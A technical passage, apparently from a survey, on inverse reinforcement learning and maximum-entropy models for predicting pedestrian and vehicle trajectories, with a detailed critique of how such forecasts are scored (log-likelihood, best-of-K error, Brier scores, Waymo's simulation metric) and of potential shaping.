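The random walk's loss is the logarithm of nine because it treats all nine moves as equally likely. The motion model is barely better because few training paths crossed any given cell, and where none did, it falls back on random guessing. MaxEnt has the lowest loss for each of the three activities in both scenes, with values from 1.519 for people approaching or leaving cars in scene B to 1.707 for people walking through scene B.

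The paper's formula for this loss averages over paths drawn from the model's own policy, so it would measure the forecast's spread, whether or not the forecast is right. This is probably a slip, because the accompanying text describes the probability of the one path the person actually took. The group uses that path as a proxy for the true distribution, which is unobservable.

MaxEnt's lead of 0.341 per step over the one-step model adds up to 34 over a walk of 100 steps, which is an enormous ratio of probabilities. But it's unclear how much of this lead comes from the learned reward, because MaxEnt knew the destination and neither of the simpler models used it. Knowing where a person is going makes their next move much easier to predict, even for a model that has learned nothing about grass or kerbs. The group also fitted the one-step model by linear regression instead of maximising its likelihood,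 which probably made it a weaker competitor. A fairer test would compare MaxEnt with and without the scene features, using a reward that depends only on distance when they are left out. The paper includes a figure of such a forecast, which ignores the pavements, but gives no loss for it.

None of the models used the direction of the previous move, and this may matter more than the choice of features. Consider a forecaster that gives probability $p$ to repeating the last move and divides the rest equally among the other eight. If people do repeat their last move with frequency $p$, its expected loss per step is

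$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{8}$$

This is below 1.594 whenever $p$ is at least 57%. If the pedestrians in these videos kept going in the same direction on at least 57% of steps, a forecaster with no reward, no map and no destination would have beaten MaxEnt. The paper doesn't report how often they did. That frequency depends on the size of the cells, since a person takes more steps in the same direction on a finer grid.

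A second experiment also suggests that much of the loss comes from the small-scale order of moves. The group gave the model the noisy output of a pedestrian tracker for the walk it was predicting. Combining this output with the learned costs reduced the distance between the estimated and real paths from 52.1 pixels to 1.4 with one tracker and from 19.9 to 5.3 with another. But this rough information about the path hardly improved the predictions of individual moves, lowering the mean loss per step only from 1.594 to 1.559.

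Kitani and colleagues then tested whether costs learned in one scene work in the other. They drew 5,000 paths from each forecast and measured the average distance, in floor-plan pixels, between these paths and the real one.

| Training scene | Tested in scene A | Tested in scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 9.85 | 7.49 |
| Scene B | 10.44 | 8.98 |

The imported costs did slightly worse than the local ones in scene A and better in scene B. The group attributes the second result to scene A's larger number of training paths. The results are encouraging for costs that depend on features, since the motion model would give no useful forecast in a scene it wasn't trained on. But the test measured the average distance of sampled paths rather than likelihood. That distance is lowest for a forecast that puts all its probability near one central path, so the table doesn't show whether the probabilities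 transferred as well.

### Hidden destinations

When the destination is unknown, the forecast for a path becomes a weighted average over possible goals $g$:

$$P(\zeta) \;=\; \sum_g P(g)\,P(\zeta \mid g)$$

The weights $P(g)$ change as the person walks, according to the same ratio of partition functions used to predict taxi destinations. But a floor can have hundreds of candidate goals. Kitani and colleagues placed them along the edge of the scene for people leaving a car or walking through, and around the outlines of the parked cars for people approaching one. Running a separate backward pass for each goal would take too long, so they swapped the start and the goals. Because the moves are deterministic, one pass outwards from the start gives the sum over paths to each candidate.

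For most activities, the distance between predicted and real paths was close to its minimum once the model had seen about 30% of the noisy track. That is early enough to be useful to a robot or a car. This pattern also fits the taxi results, where the first part of a trip ruled out most destinations but often left a few in the same direction.

Log-likelihood per step is a poor way to detect errors about the destination. Suppose two otherwise identical models predict a walk towards one of 100 equally likely goals, and only the first is given the right goal. The second averages its predictions over the goals, so it gives the walk at least a hundredth of the probability that the first does. Its log-likelihood for the whole walk is therefore lower by at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. On a walk of 100 steps, this is 0.046 per step, far less than the differences in the table of losses above. But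 the destination largely determines where the person will be in ten seconds, which a robot needs to predict. To detect errors about the destination, a researcher should score the predicted position at that time or report the loss on the destination separately.

Like the grid models, later systems for cars use destinations to predict paths. *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction* (Rehder and Kloeden, 2015) treats the destination as a hidden variable, which turns prediction into a planning problem, and includes the pedestrian's dynamics as well as the surroundings. In *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks* (Rehder, Wirth and colleagues, 2017), a neural network predicts a distribution over destinations and passes it to a planning stage. The group trained both parts as a single network by IRL, so errors in the predicted path can also correct the predicted destinations, and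 nobody has to list the goals in advance.

### Other people

The simplest way to include other people is to make them features of the reward, so that the reward for a cell is lower when someone is close to it. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, used a neural network to learn such a reward from a large public set of pedestrian paths, with features describing people's positions relative to one another. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) learned cost maps from the paths of nearby people and the geometry of the scene. They smoothed the maps so that a few demonstrations would be enough to cover places the demonstrators had not visited.

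These methods predict one person at a time, with everyone else's movement as an input. That works less well when two people are each waiting to see what the other does. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and each passes on their own left or right equally often, but they always choose the same side and so never collide. A model that forecasts them separately gives 25% to each of the four combinations, which puts half of its probability on collisions even though its forecast for each person is perfectly calibrated. A joint forecast gives 50% to each of the two combinations that really happen, and its log score is −0.69 per encounter instead of −1.39.

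A joint forecast on a grid quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of people grows. With 4,400 cells, two people have about 20 million joint positions and four have nearly 400 trillion. In *Off The Beaten Sidewalk*, Anderson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2020) give this failure to scale to interactions as a reason to avoid methods that solve a Markov decision process.

In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues represented each person's path as a smooth curve instead of using a grid, and assigned a probability to the whole set of curves in an encounter. Each combination $\psi$ of who passes whom on which side has a probability proportional to $e^{-\theta_{\text{hom}}^\top f_{\text{hom}}(\psi)}$, and within that combination each set of curves $x$ has a density proportional to $e^{-\theta^\top f(x)}$. Because of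 the minus signs, the weights act as costs. The curves have velocities and accelerations, which the features can include, so the model accounts for momentum.

Matching the average features requires an integral over all possible curves. An earlier version of the method by Kuderer and colleagues represented each combination of sides by its single best set of curves. But real people don't walk optimally, so their paths score worse on average than the best ones. The fitting procedure could match those averages only by giving more probability to combinations that people rarely choose. Kretzschmar and colleagues instead drew samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the density to move towards probable curves. These samples include small imperfections, so the fitting procedure no longer has to favor unusual combinations.

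They tested the model on two datasets. The first contains 81 encounters from an hour in which four people walked between numbered locations in a room of about 11 by 8 metres, reading and memorising newspaper articles so that they would pay less attention to how they walked. The second contains 71 encounters, each involving three to five people, from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. In five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn, the new model matched people's average features more closely than the earlier version and two standard crowd simulators. It also had smaller errors in metres over the following four seconds. They note that comparing features favours their model, because the others aren't trained directly to match them, and consider the error in metres fairer. All the models received each person's final position as a known target.

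The group didn't report likelihoods. The two simulators, like a maximum margin planner, predict a single path for each person, so they have no likelihoods to report. The new model defines a density, but scoring a held-out encounter requires its normaliser, which sampling doesn't. A model can therefore fit well by this method and produce realistic samples without anyone knowing what probability it gives to a real walk.

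The group evaluated the model with human judgements rather than likelihood. Ten people each watched 40 animated encounters and judged whether the paths were human. They accepted 79% of the real recordings, 68% of the new model's samples, 40% of the earlier version's and 35% of the social forces simulator's. Each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so the gap between 68% and 40% is well beyond chance. However, this test doesn't measure whether the model gives paths the right probabilities. If everyone in the animations passed on the left, each encounter would still look natural, and a viewer could not tell that people pass on the right in half of real encounters.

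The group also used the model to steer a robotic wheelchair through an office, with the robot included as one of the walkers in the joint forecast. The wheelchair follows its own path in the most probable outcome and replans five times a second. This method assumes that people will cooperate with the robot as they do with each other, which the group considers reasonable in an office but not in an evacuation.

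### Separate rewards for each walker

Kretzschmar and colleagues learned one set of weights for all pedestrians. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2025) gives each pedestrian separate weights, since some people care more about keeping their distance and others about arriving quickly. Its algorithm updates one person's weights at a time, predicts everyone's movement with a solver for dynamic games, and repeats until the features of the predicted trajectories match those of the real ones.

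The group measured the distance between predicted and real positions, both averaged over the path (average displacement error) and at its end. On paths from a busy university crossing called Speedway, the multi-agent model had errors of 0.26 and 0.60 metres, compared with 0.40 and 0.80 for single-agent MaxEnt. These are reductions of 35% and 25%, although the abstract describes them as more than a twofold improvement. Averaged over five older pedestrian datasets, the errors fell by more than half, from 0.52 and 1.17 metres to 0.22 and 0.36. The best neural forecasters did about as well on those datasets.

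The Speedway result needs caution because of how the group built the test. After filtering, they had 20 recorded paths, five in each of four directions. They formed 500 three-person scenes by combining these paths in every possible way within four sets of directions. Most of the scenes are therefore unlikely to be real encounters, and people who crossed at different times can't have been avoiding each other. The same path also appears in many scenes. The group reports a 60–40 split between training and test data, but not whether they kept each path on only one side. If they didn't, the test contained paths that were also used in training.

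The width of the forecasts is also uncertain. Each person's next action follows a bell curve whose covariance comes from the curvature of the learned cost. When people walk in straight lines at a steady speed, the approximated cost has almost no curvature, and the calculation can give a matrix that isn't a valid covariance. The group fixes this by adding to the diagonal, using a hand-picked rule. They say this reduces the randomness of people's actions, although adding a positive amount to a variance increases it. Either way, the spread of the forecast depends partly on a numerical repair, and displacement error is a poor test of that spread. Held-out likelihood or coverage would show whether the spread matches how much people vary.

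### Adjusting confidence while a person walks

All these models fail when a person responds to something the model doesn't include. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who walks round a coffee spill that the robot can't detect. The model predicts that the person will continue straight to a known goal, so the robot may fly into the person's path.

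Their method predicts each action $u$ from position $x$ with the action-based formula and an extra factor $\beta$:

$$P(u \mid x;\beta) \;=\; \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

$Q$ is the reward of the best route that starts with $u$, and $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature. Cognitive scientists call $\beta$ a person's rationality, because the person acts at random when $\beta$ is zero and always takes the best action when it is very high. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the model, because someone who avoids a spill is rational but appears irrational to a robot whose model doesn't include the spill.

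The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) \;\propto\; P(u \mid x;\beta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\beta)$$

Suppose a person is 5 metres from the goal and moves 1 metre at a time in one of eight directions. With $\beta = 5$, the model gives a 74% probability to a step straight towards the goal and 0.3% to a step directly to the left. With $\beta = 0.5$, these probabilities are 20% and 11%. If the robot is initially 90% sure that $\beta$ is 5 rather than 0.5 and the person steps left, that probability falls to 19%, and the next forecast spreads out in all directions. A step straight towards the goal would then raise it to only about 47%. The robot therefore becomes cautious faster than it regains confidence, which is usually safer than the reverse.

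The update is fast because $Q$, unlike the soft values of full MaxEnt, doesn't depend on $\beta$.

The method also limits how far its log loss can exceed that of the best single value for each person. If ten values start out equally probable, the averaged forecast gives any path at least a tenth of the probability that the best value gives it. Its total loss is therefore at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ higher, or 0.023 per step over 100 steps. Fisac and colleagues gradually shift the probabilities back towards equality, so that old observations count for less. This weakens the guarantee but lets the robot react when a person's behaviour changes during a walk.

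They demonstrated the method with a small quadcopter that flies at up to 0.25 metres per second around a person walking at about 1 metre per second. The quadcopter is slower than the person, so it has to move out of the way early. The planner accepts only paths with a predicted collision probability of at most 1%, but the actual probability is sure to stay within that limit only if the predicted probabilities are right. The method also assumes that the person won't react to the robot, whereas Kretzschmar and colleagues assumed the opposite.

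Lowering $\beta$ makes a forecast less wrong without making it informative. A person avoiding a spill will go round it on one side or the other, but the widened forecast also gives probability to turning back. If the person is heading for a goal that the robot doesn't know about, the best $\beta$ may be close to zero, which makes the forecast little better than a random walk. The robot's model then needs a new goal or feature, and a long run of low $\beta$ is a sign of this.

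Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the idea to a neural network that predicts a bell curve over a driver's steering and acceleration, with no learned reward. They divide the covariance by $\beta$, which is equivalent to raising the density to the power $\beta$ and renormalising, so this is still a temperature change. Their $\beta$ can't exceed 1, so it can only widen the network's forecast. The automated car then avoids every position that the other driver could reach with the more probable actions. In one scenario, a driver made an unexpected U-turn at a junction. The two cars crashed without the adjustment, but with it the automated car detected the possible collision two seconds earlier and stopped in time.

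## Scoring forecasts of continuous motion

Most recent forecasters of pedestrians and cars are neural networks that output positions in metres instead of choosing among grid cells or road segments. A forecast position almost never coincides exactly with the real one, so researchers measure the distance between them. If $\hat y_t$ is the forecast position at step $t$ and $y_t$ the real one, the two standard measures are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE):

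$$\text{ADE} = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat y_T - y_T \rVert$$

On ETH-UCY, a benchmark of five pedestrian scenes, a model sees 3.2 seconds of walking and forecasts 12 positions over the next 4.8 seconds. Pang, Zhao and colleagues list an ADE of 0.79 metres and an FDE of 1.59 metres for a simple linear forecast in *Trajectory Prediction with Latent Belief Energy-Based Model*.

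These measures work well for a single predicted path, but they can't reward a model for predicting that people will take different paths. Suppose half the people at a fork end up 3 metres to the left of a wall and half 3 metres to the right. A forecast that everyone walks into the wall is off by 3 metres each time. A forecast that everyone goes left is off by 0 or 6 metres, which also averages 3. If the researcher squares the distances, the forecast that everyone walks into the wall scores best, with an average of 9 against 18.

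### The best of K guesses

To avoid this, researchers let the model draw $K$ paths and score only the one closest to the real path. Pang and colleagues use $K = 20$, following earlier work. A model that covers both sides of the wall now gets an error near zero, but the measure creates a different incentive.

Suppose 90% of people at a junction walk straight on, 10% turn left, and the two endpoints are 6 metres apart. A model that draws 20 paths with the true probabilities has a 12% chance of drawing no left turn, so the expected endpoint error of its closest path is about $0.10 \times 0.12 \times 6 = 0.073$ metres. A model that gives each option 50% almost always draws both, so its expected error is practically zero. But the model with the true probabilities has the better log score, −0.325 compared with −0.693.

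If the model gives the left turn probability $p$, its expected error is

$$6\,\big[\,0.1\,(1-p)^K + 0.9\,p^K\,\big]$$

which is lowest when $p/(1-p) = (1/9)^{1/(K-1)}$. With two guesses the best $p$ is 10%, the true probability, because the formula is then proportional to the expected Brier score. With three guesses it is 25%, and with twenty it is 47%. Best-of-20 error is therefore not a proper score.

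Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, study the same effect for continuous positions. They conclude that when only the best of many guesses is scored, the forecast with the lowest expected error is approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled to integrate to one. If the true density is a bell curve, this forecast is 41% too wide. To check, they drew 50,000 points from a bell curve and measured the error of the best of 256 guesses drawn from that curve raised to different powers. The error was lowest at a power of one half.

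The theorem is stated for any number of dimensions, but the square root seems to be right only in one. In $n$ dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest of $K$ guesses is proportional to $(K P(y))^{-1/n}$, where $P$ is the forecast density. Minimising the average of this distance gives a density proportional to the true one raised to the power $n/(n+1)$. This power is one half on a line and two thirds on a plane. The distortion at the junction is much stronger than either, because a wide gap separates the two endpoints.

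In some benchmarks, models submit a short list of paths with a probability for each. Best-of-$K$ error ignores those probabilities, so swapping 90% and 10% between two paths doesn't change the score. Argoverse, a driving benchmark, accounts for the probabilities with a Brier-weighted error. This adds $(1-p)^2$ to the endpoint error of the closest of six submitted paths, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that path.

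This makes the score depend on the probabilities, but it isn't a proper score when there are more than two options. Suppose cars leave a junction by three exits in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and two models each submit an accurate path to every exit. A model that assigns the true shares as probabilities has an average penalty of 0.324, while one that assigns two thirds, one third and zero has a lower penalty of 0.300. The full Brier score would prevent this by also adding the squared probabilities of the paths the car did not take. The Argoverse measure also adds metres to a number without units, so measuring distance in feet would reduce the relative weight of the probabilities to less than a third.

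### Densities in place of probabilities

Log-likelihood still works for continuous motion, but the model assigns a density, which is probability per unit of area or volume. Suppose a model forecasts a pedestrian's position as a round bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the person ends up at the centre, the density there is 0.64 per square metre, and the log score, which is its natural logarithm, is −0.45. In centimetres, the same forecast has a density of 0.000064 per square centimetre and a log score of −9.66. The change of units lowers the score by 9.21 for every position, or by about 111 for a path of 12 positions.

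Densities can also exceed one, so zero is no longer the best possible score. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the density at the centre is 15.9 per square metre and the log score is +2.77. A single score means little without its units, but the difference between two models' scores is still meaningful if both use the same coordinates, because a change of units shifts both scores equally.

A more serious problem is that the score may have no upper limit. Many recorded cars are stationary, and software may record each one at exactly the same position at every step. A model can put 1% of its probability in a narrow spike at that position. This lowers its score on every other car by at most about 0.01, while making the spike a thousand times narrower adds 13.8 per forecast position for each stationary car. By narrowing the spike further, the model can raise its average score to any level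 without learning anything about moving traffic.

*R2P2* (Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza, 2018) prevents this by adding a little random noise to the recorded positions in both training and testing. The noise has a variance of 0.001 square metres, or a standard deviation of about 3 centimetres. No forecast can predict the noise, so the average score can't exceed about 2.03 per coordinate. The size of the noise affects the scores, so likelihoods from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same noise.

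### Mixtures and samples

A common way to give a network a density is to have it output several possible futures, each with a probability $\pi_k$ and a bell curve around every future position:

$$p(y_{1:T}) \;=\; \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal N(y_t;\, \mu_{k,t}, \Sigma_{k,t})$$

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses such a mixture, with three futures, to predict the cars around an automated vehicle. Training adjusts only the future closest to what happened and raises its probability. This is simpler than maximising the full likelihood, but not equivalent. If two of the futures are identical and each has a probability of 50%, the training loss is 0.69 higher than the true log loss, because it leaves out the second one's probability.

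The product over $t$ is also a strong assumption because it treats errors within one future as independent from step to step. But a person who walks faster than expected will be ahead of the forecast at every step. Adding futures, such as one for fast walkers and one for slow walkers, can represent some of this dependence.

Other networks generate sample paths without providing a density at all. Thiede and Brahma recommend estimating one with a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bell curve on each of $N$ sampled positions and averages them:

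$$\hat p_t(y) \;=\; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal N(y;\, \hat y_t^{(i)}, h^2 I)$$

The bandwidth $h$ is the width of each small curve, and it can change which model scores higher. Suppose real positions have a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction. One model forecasts this correctly, and an overconfident model forecasts 0.5 metres. Their true expected log scores are −2.84 and −4.45. With many samples and a bandwidth of 0.87 metres, the estimate widens the overconfident forecast to almost exactly the right spread, and its score rises to −2.84. The correct forecast becomes too wide, and its score falls to −2.97. A very small bandwidth makes the estimate too narrow around each sample, so any real position that falls between the samples gets a density near zero.

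Thiede and Brahma choose the bandwidth that best fits further samples from the same model. This rule is sensible because it doesn't use the real paths, so the choice of bandwidth can't correct a bad forecast. They also describe an explicit correction, which raises the estimated density to a power, renormalises it, and picks the power that gives real positions the highest likelihood. This is equivalent to fitting a temperature. On pedestrian and highway data, the correction improved the likelihood of models trained on best-of-$K$ error.

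They estimate each time step separately, because a position has only two dimensions and a 12-step path has 24, too many to cover with samples. Like the Brier score for separate road segments, this score ignores how the steps fit together. Suppose people are equally likely to walk along either side of a corridor and never switch sides. A model whose walkers jump between the sides at random scores as well as a correct model. If whole 12-step paths were scored instead, the jumping model would get −8.3 for the choice of sides, while the correct model would get −0.69.

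Salzmann and colleagues used this kind of estimate to evaluate Trajectron++ (2020), a neural model that forecasts the motion of pedestrians and vehicles. Such estimates have not replaced distance errors. Pang and colleagues put their likelihood results in a supplement and based their main comparison on best-of-20 error, because few earlier papers had reported likelihoods on the same benchmarks.

### Scoring in both directions

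Log-likelihood checks whether a model covers what people do, but it is lenient about implausible extra paths. A model that sends a fifth of its samples into walls and is otherwise perfect loses only $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$ per path. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore combine two cross-entropies:

$$\underbrace{-\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\,\log q(x)}_{\text{coverage}} \;+\; \beta\;\underbrace{\big(-\,\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\,\log \tilde p(x)\big)}_{\text{plausibility}}$$

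Here $p$ is the distribution of real paths and $q$ is the model's. The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second measures how probable paths drawn from the model are under $\tilde p$, a simple approximation of human driving. One version of $\tilde p$ uses a neural network to learn a cost for each place on the map, then exponentiates the negative costs and normalises them, much as MaxEnt does.

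The plausibility term doesn't penalise a model for missing options, so a model that always produces the single most plausible path gets the best score on that term. Adding the term to the log loss also makes the total improper. At the junction where 90% of people go straight on, even with a perfect $\tilde p$, the forecast probability of going straight that gives the best expected total is 91.7% when $\beta = 0.1$ and 96.8% when $\beta = 1$. This bias may be acceptable in training if it prevents sampled paths from running into walls. For evaluation, it's better to report the two terms separately, as Rhinehart and colleagues do.

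The R2P2 paper tested its models on about three hours of mostly suburban driving in northern California. R2P2 uses reversible steps to turn random noise into a path, so the exact density of any path can be computed. The main competitor was a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which generates samples but whose density can't be computed exactly, so its likelihood in the table is an estimate. Higher is better for likelihood and plausibility, and lower is better for error.

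| Model | Log-likelihood | Best-of-12 squared error | Plausibility of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | about 10.1 | 1.68 | −122.2 |
| R2P2, linear | 64.0 | 2.34 | −144.5 |
| R2P2, recurrent network | 70.2 | 1.53 | −125.0 |
| R2P2, recurrent network, β = 0.1 | 66.9 | 1.86 | −119.0 |

The CVAE beats the linear version of R2P2 on the closest of 12 predicted paths and on plausibility, but its likelihood is about 54 lower. The linear model uses only the car's past positions, without a map, yet it gets most of the way to the best likelihood. Much of the score must therefore come from how smoothly cars move, just as momentum mattered for pedestrians on a grid. This means a much higher likelihood for whole paths can be weak evidence that a model predicts which way a car will turn.

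### Waymo's score for simulated traffic

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, ranks traffic simulators. The score is based on the approximate likelihood that the simulations give to what the real road users did. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, a model gets one second of recorded traffic and a map, then simulates 32 joint futures for everyone in the scene, up to 128 road users. Each future lasts 8 seconds.

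The program scores one property at a time, such as a car's speed, rather than estimating a density for whole futures. It sorts the simulated values into bins and finds how much probability they give to the recorded value. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists the nine original properties. Four describe motion, three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and two describe whether vehicles stay on the road. The program combines the property scores into a weighted average between 0 and 1. Collisions have a larger weight than distances because they matter more for safety, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains.

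Scoring properties separately makes the task manageable, but a simulator can get every property right on average and still combine them in ways no driver would. The final number also isn't a proper score, because it averages likelihoods rather than log-likelihoods across scenes. Thirty-two simulations also give little information about rare events, since a manoeuvre with a true probability of 2% will be missing from all 32 more than half the time.

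The top scores on the 2025 leaderboard are very close. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a neural simulator fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, and *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports 0.7852 for TrajTok. For comparison, the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 under the 2024 rules.

A higher score doesn't always mean safer driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving with cars that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART scored 0.755 and the self-taught cars 0.725, although SMART collided more often. This is partly reasonable, since the score measures resemblance to people, but errors in the recordings also affect it. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025)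 describes a scene where sensor noise makes a real car appear to hit the edge of the road. A simulator that keeps the car on the road loses points for not reproducing the apparent collision. The paper estimates that about 6% of the validation scenes have this problem.

In 2025 Waymo added traffic-light violations to its score and introduced a new filter to decide which vehicles count towards time to collision, so older results are not directly comparable with newer ones. *RLFTSim* (2026) recomputes the older results with the new weights by assuming that every older model has a perfect traffic-light score, which can only raise those models' scores. The same paper uses the Waymo score as the reward for training its own simulator, so the simulator may learn to exploit the score's flaws as well as to drive realistically. Waymo is holding no formal contests in 2026, but its leaderboards remain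 open.

### Learned costs inside a neural forecaster

Most of these systems have no reward function, but some still learn a cost and exponentiate it. Pang and colleagues do this with an energy-based model, in which the "energy" of an outcome plays the part of its cost. They avoid an integral over all possible paths by defining the cost on a list of 16 numbers, $z$, that summarises what a pedestrian is about to do:

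$$p(z \mid \text{context}) \;\propto\; e^{-C(z,\,\text{context})}\; p_0(z)$$

The context is the recent paths of the person and the people nearby, and $p_0$ is a standard normal distribution. To forecast, the program starts from a random $z$ and takes 20 small steps towards lower cost, adding noise each time. One network turns the final $z$ into a rough plan of four future positions, and another fills in the complete path.

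Training resembles MaxEnt. One network converts each real path into a value of $z$, and training lowers the cost of these values while raising the cost of values the model generates. The two adjustments balance when the real and generated values are alike. This condition replaces MaxEnt's matching of feature counts.

The best-of-20 ADE on ETH-UCY was 0.21 metres, compared with 0.29 for the strongest earlier model compared. On the Stanford Drone benchmark it was 8.87, against 9.96. When Pang and colleagues replaced the learned cost with a simple bell curve that depends on the context but kept the four-position plan, the Stanford Drone error rose only to 9.53, so the learned cost reduced the error by about 7%. Without the plan, the learned cost mattered much more, reducing the error from 18.61 to 10.28. These best-of-20 errors show that the samples cover the real paths well, but not whether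 the exponentiated cost gives those paths the right probabilities.

### Ranking a list of candidate paths

Researchers who study driving also use MaxEnt in a form closer to the original. They generate a short list of candidate paths and use a learned reward to divide the probability among them, instead of integrating over all possible motions.

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this to drivers on US 101, a Los Angeles highway. For each five-second stretch of driving, a program generates about 30 candidate trajectories, one smooth curve for each combination of target speed and lane choice. The 11 target speeds range from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above it, and the lane choices are to stay in the lane or move left or right, where those lanes exist. A simulation then plays out each candidate, with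 nearby cars braking if the driver gets too close.

The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, including speed, acceleration, closeness to the cars in front and behind, and how much braking the driver forces on others. The weight on collisions is fixed at −10, and the fit learns the rest. With $M$ candidates $\zeta_j$, the model gives the driver's real path $\zeta$ the probability

$$P(\zeta) \;\approx\; \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta_j}}}$$

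With separate weights for each of 100 drivers, the average log-likelihood on the training data was −2.062, which corresponds to a typical probability of 12.7%. Giving 30 candidates equal probability would assign each one 3.3%, a log-likelihood of −3.40. A single set of weights for all drivers, learned from 150 stretches by 20 drivers, reached −2.411 on its own training data.

These figures depend on the list of candidates, just as scores for routes depend on the resolution of the map. If the program tried target speeds at intervals of half a metre per second, the list would be about twice as long and the log-likelihood would fall by about 0.69. Dividing each probability by the width of the speed range its candidate represents would give a density and largely remove this effect.

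The formula also leaves the real path out of the sum, so its result isn't strictly a probability. If all 30 candidates have the same reward and the real path's reward is higher by 4, the formula gives $e^4/30 = 1.82$. Including the real path in the sum would give 0.65.

One of the paper's comparisons shows how the list of candidates can make the log-likelihood misleading. When the simulated cars nearby followed their recorded paths instead of reacting, the training log-likelihood improved from −2.062 to −2.016, but the error on test data rose from 2.07 to 2.15 metres. The group attributes this to the many candidates that now ended in a crash a real driver would have braked to avoid. Those candidates received almost no probability, which left more for the real path. If 10 of 30 otherwise equal candidates crash, the log-likelihood rises by 0.41 even though the model has learned nothing new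 about the driver.

The paper reports the final distance between the real path and the closest of the three most probable candidates. It gives no log-likelihood for the test data.

| Model | Average final error on test data |
|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Hand-written driving rules | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The comparison allowed the learned rewards three predictions and the other two models one, which exaggerates the learned rewards' lead. The advantage of personal rewards is also uncertain. The group cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of footage into 50 five-second stretches, which must overlap heavily, then randomly chose 35 for training and 15 for testing. Most test stretches therefore share about four of their five seconds with a training stretch from the same driver. Holding out the last part of each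 drive would better test whether the personal weights describe a lasting preference.

Huang and colleagues extended the method to city streets with the mixture forecaster described earlier, using Waymo data and 10 to 30 candidates per scene. They replaced the real path with the candidate that ended closest to it, so the probabilities do add up to one. On 2,246 test scenes, this closest candidate was among the three most probable 69.9% of the time, and the best of the three ended 2.78 metres from the real position on average. Cost functions learned by a maximum margin method did almost as well, as we would expect, because both measures use only the ranking of the candidates.

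Zhan and colleagues scored the probabilities in their highway-ramp test, which had four possible reactions to a merging car. On 708 test samples, MaxEnt had a Brier score of 0.182 (divided by the number of reactions; lower is better), compared with 0.140 for a hidden Markov model and 0.110 for a neural mixture model. Giving each reaction 25% would score 0.188, so MaxEnt hardly improved on equal probabilities.

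They then weighted the errors by how dangerous each mistaken reaction would have been, which reversed the ranking. MaxEnt scored 0.205, the neural mixture 0.236 and the hidden Markov model 0.255. They suggest that MaxEnt avoids dangerous mistakes because it learns a cost instead of fitting the data distribution directly. But equal probabilities would score about 0.203 by their formula, slightly better than all three models, so MaxEnt may have scored best of the three only because its forecasts were more spread out.

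## What a good predictive score shows about the reward

Held-out log-likelihood depends on the reward only through the model's path probabilities, so two rewards that produce the same probabilities get the same log-likelihood on any test set. They also get the same Brier score, calibration error and path match. Collecting more trips can't distinguish between them, so a good score for one supports both.

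### Moving reward between steps

In the earlier example of three routes to work, River Road and Market Street share a bridge. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for crossing the bridge and subtract 2 from the reward for whichever road follows.

| Step | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rest of River Road | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Rest of Market Street | −1 | −3 |
| Ring road | −3 | −3 |

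The three routes still have total rewards of −1, −1.5 and −3, so their probabilities remain 57.4%, 34.8% and 7.8%. But the reward now describes a driver who enjoys the bridge instead of one who puts up with it.

This is an example of potential shaping. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, and each step's reward changes to

$$\text{reward}'(s,a,s') \;=\; \text{reward}(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

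In the table, $\Phi$ is 2 at the far end of the bridge and 0 everywhere else. Along a path, the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

$$\text{reward}'(\zeta) \;=\; \text{reward}(\zeta) + \Phi(\text{goal}) - \Phi(\text{start})$$

For any potential, every path between the same two endpoints gains the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

Some features are potential differences. Net climb, the height gained minus the height lost, is the same for every route between two places, so no number of trips can determine its weight. Total climb varies between routes, so a model can learn a weight for it.

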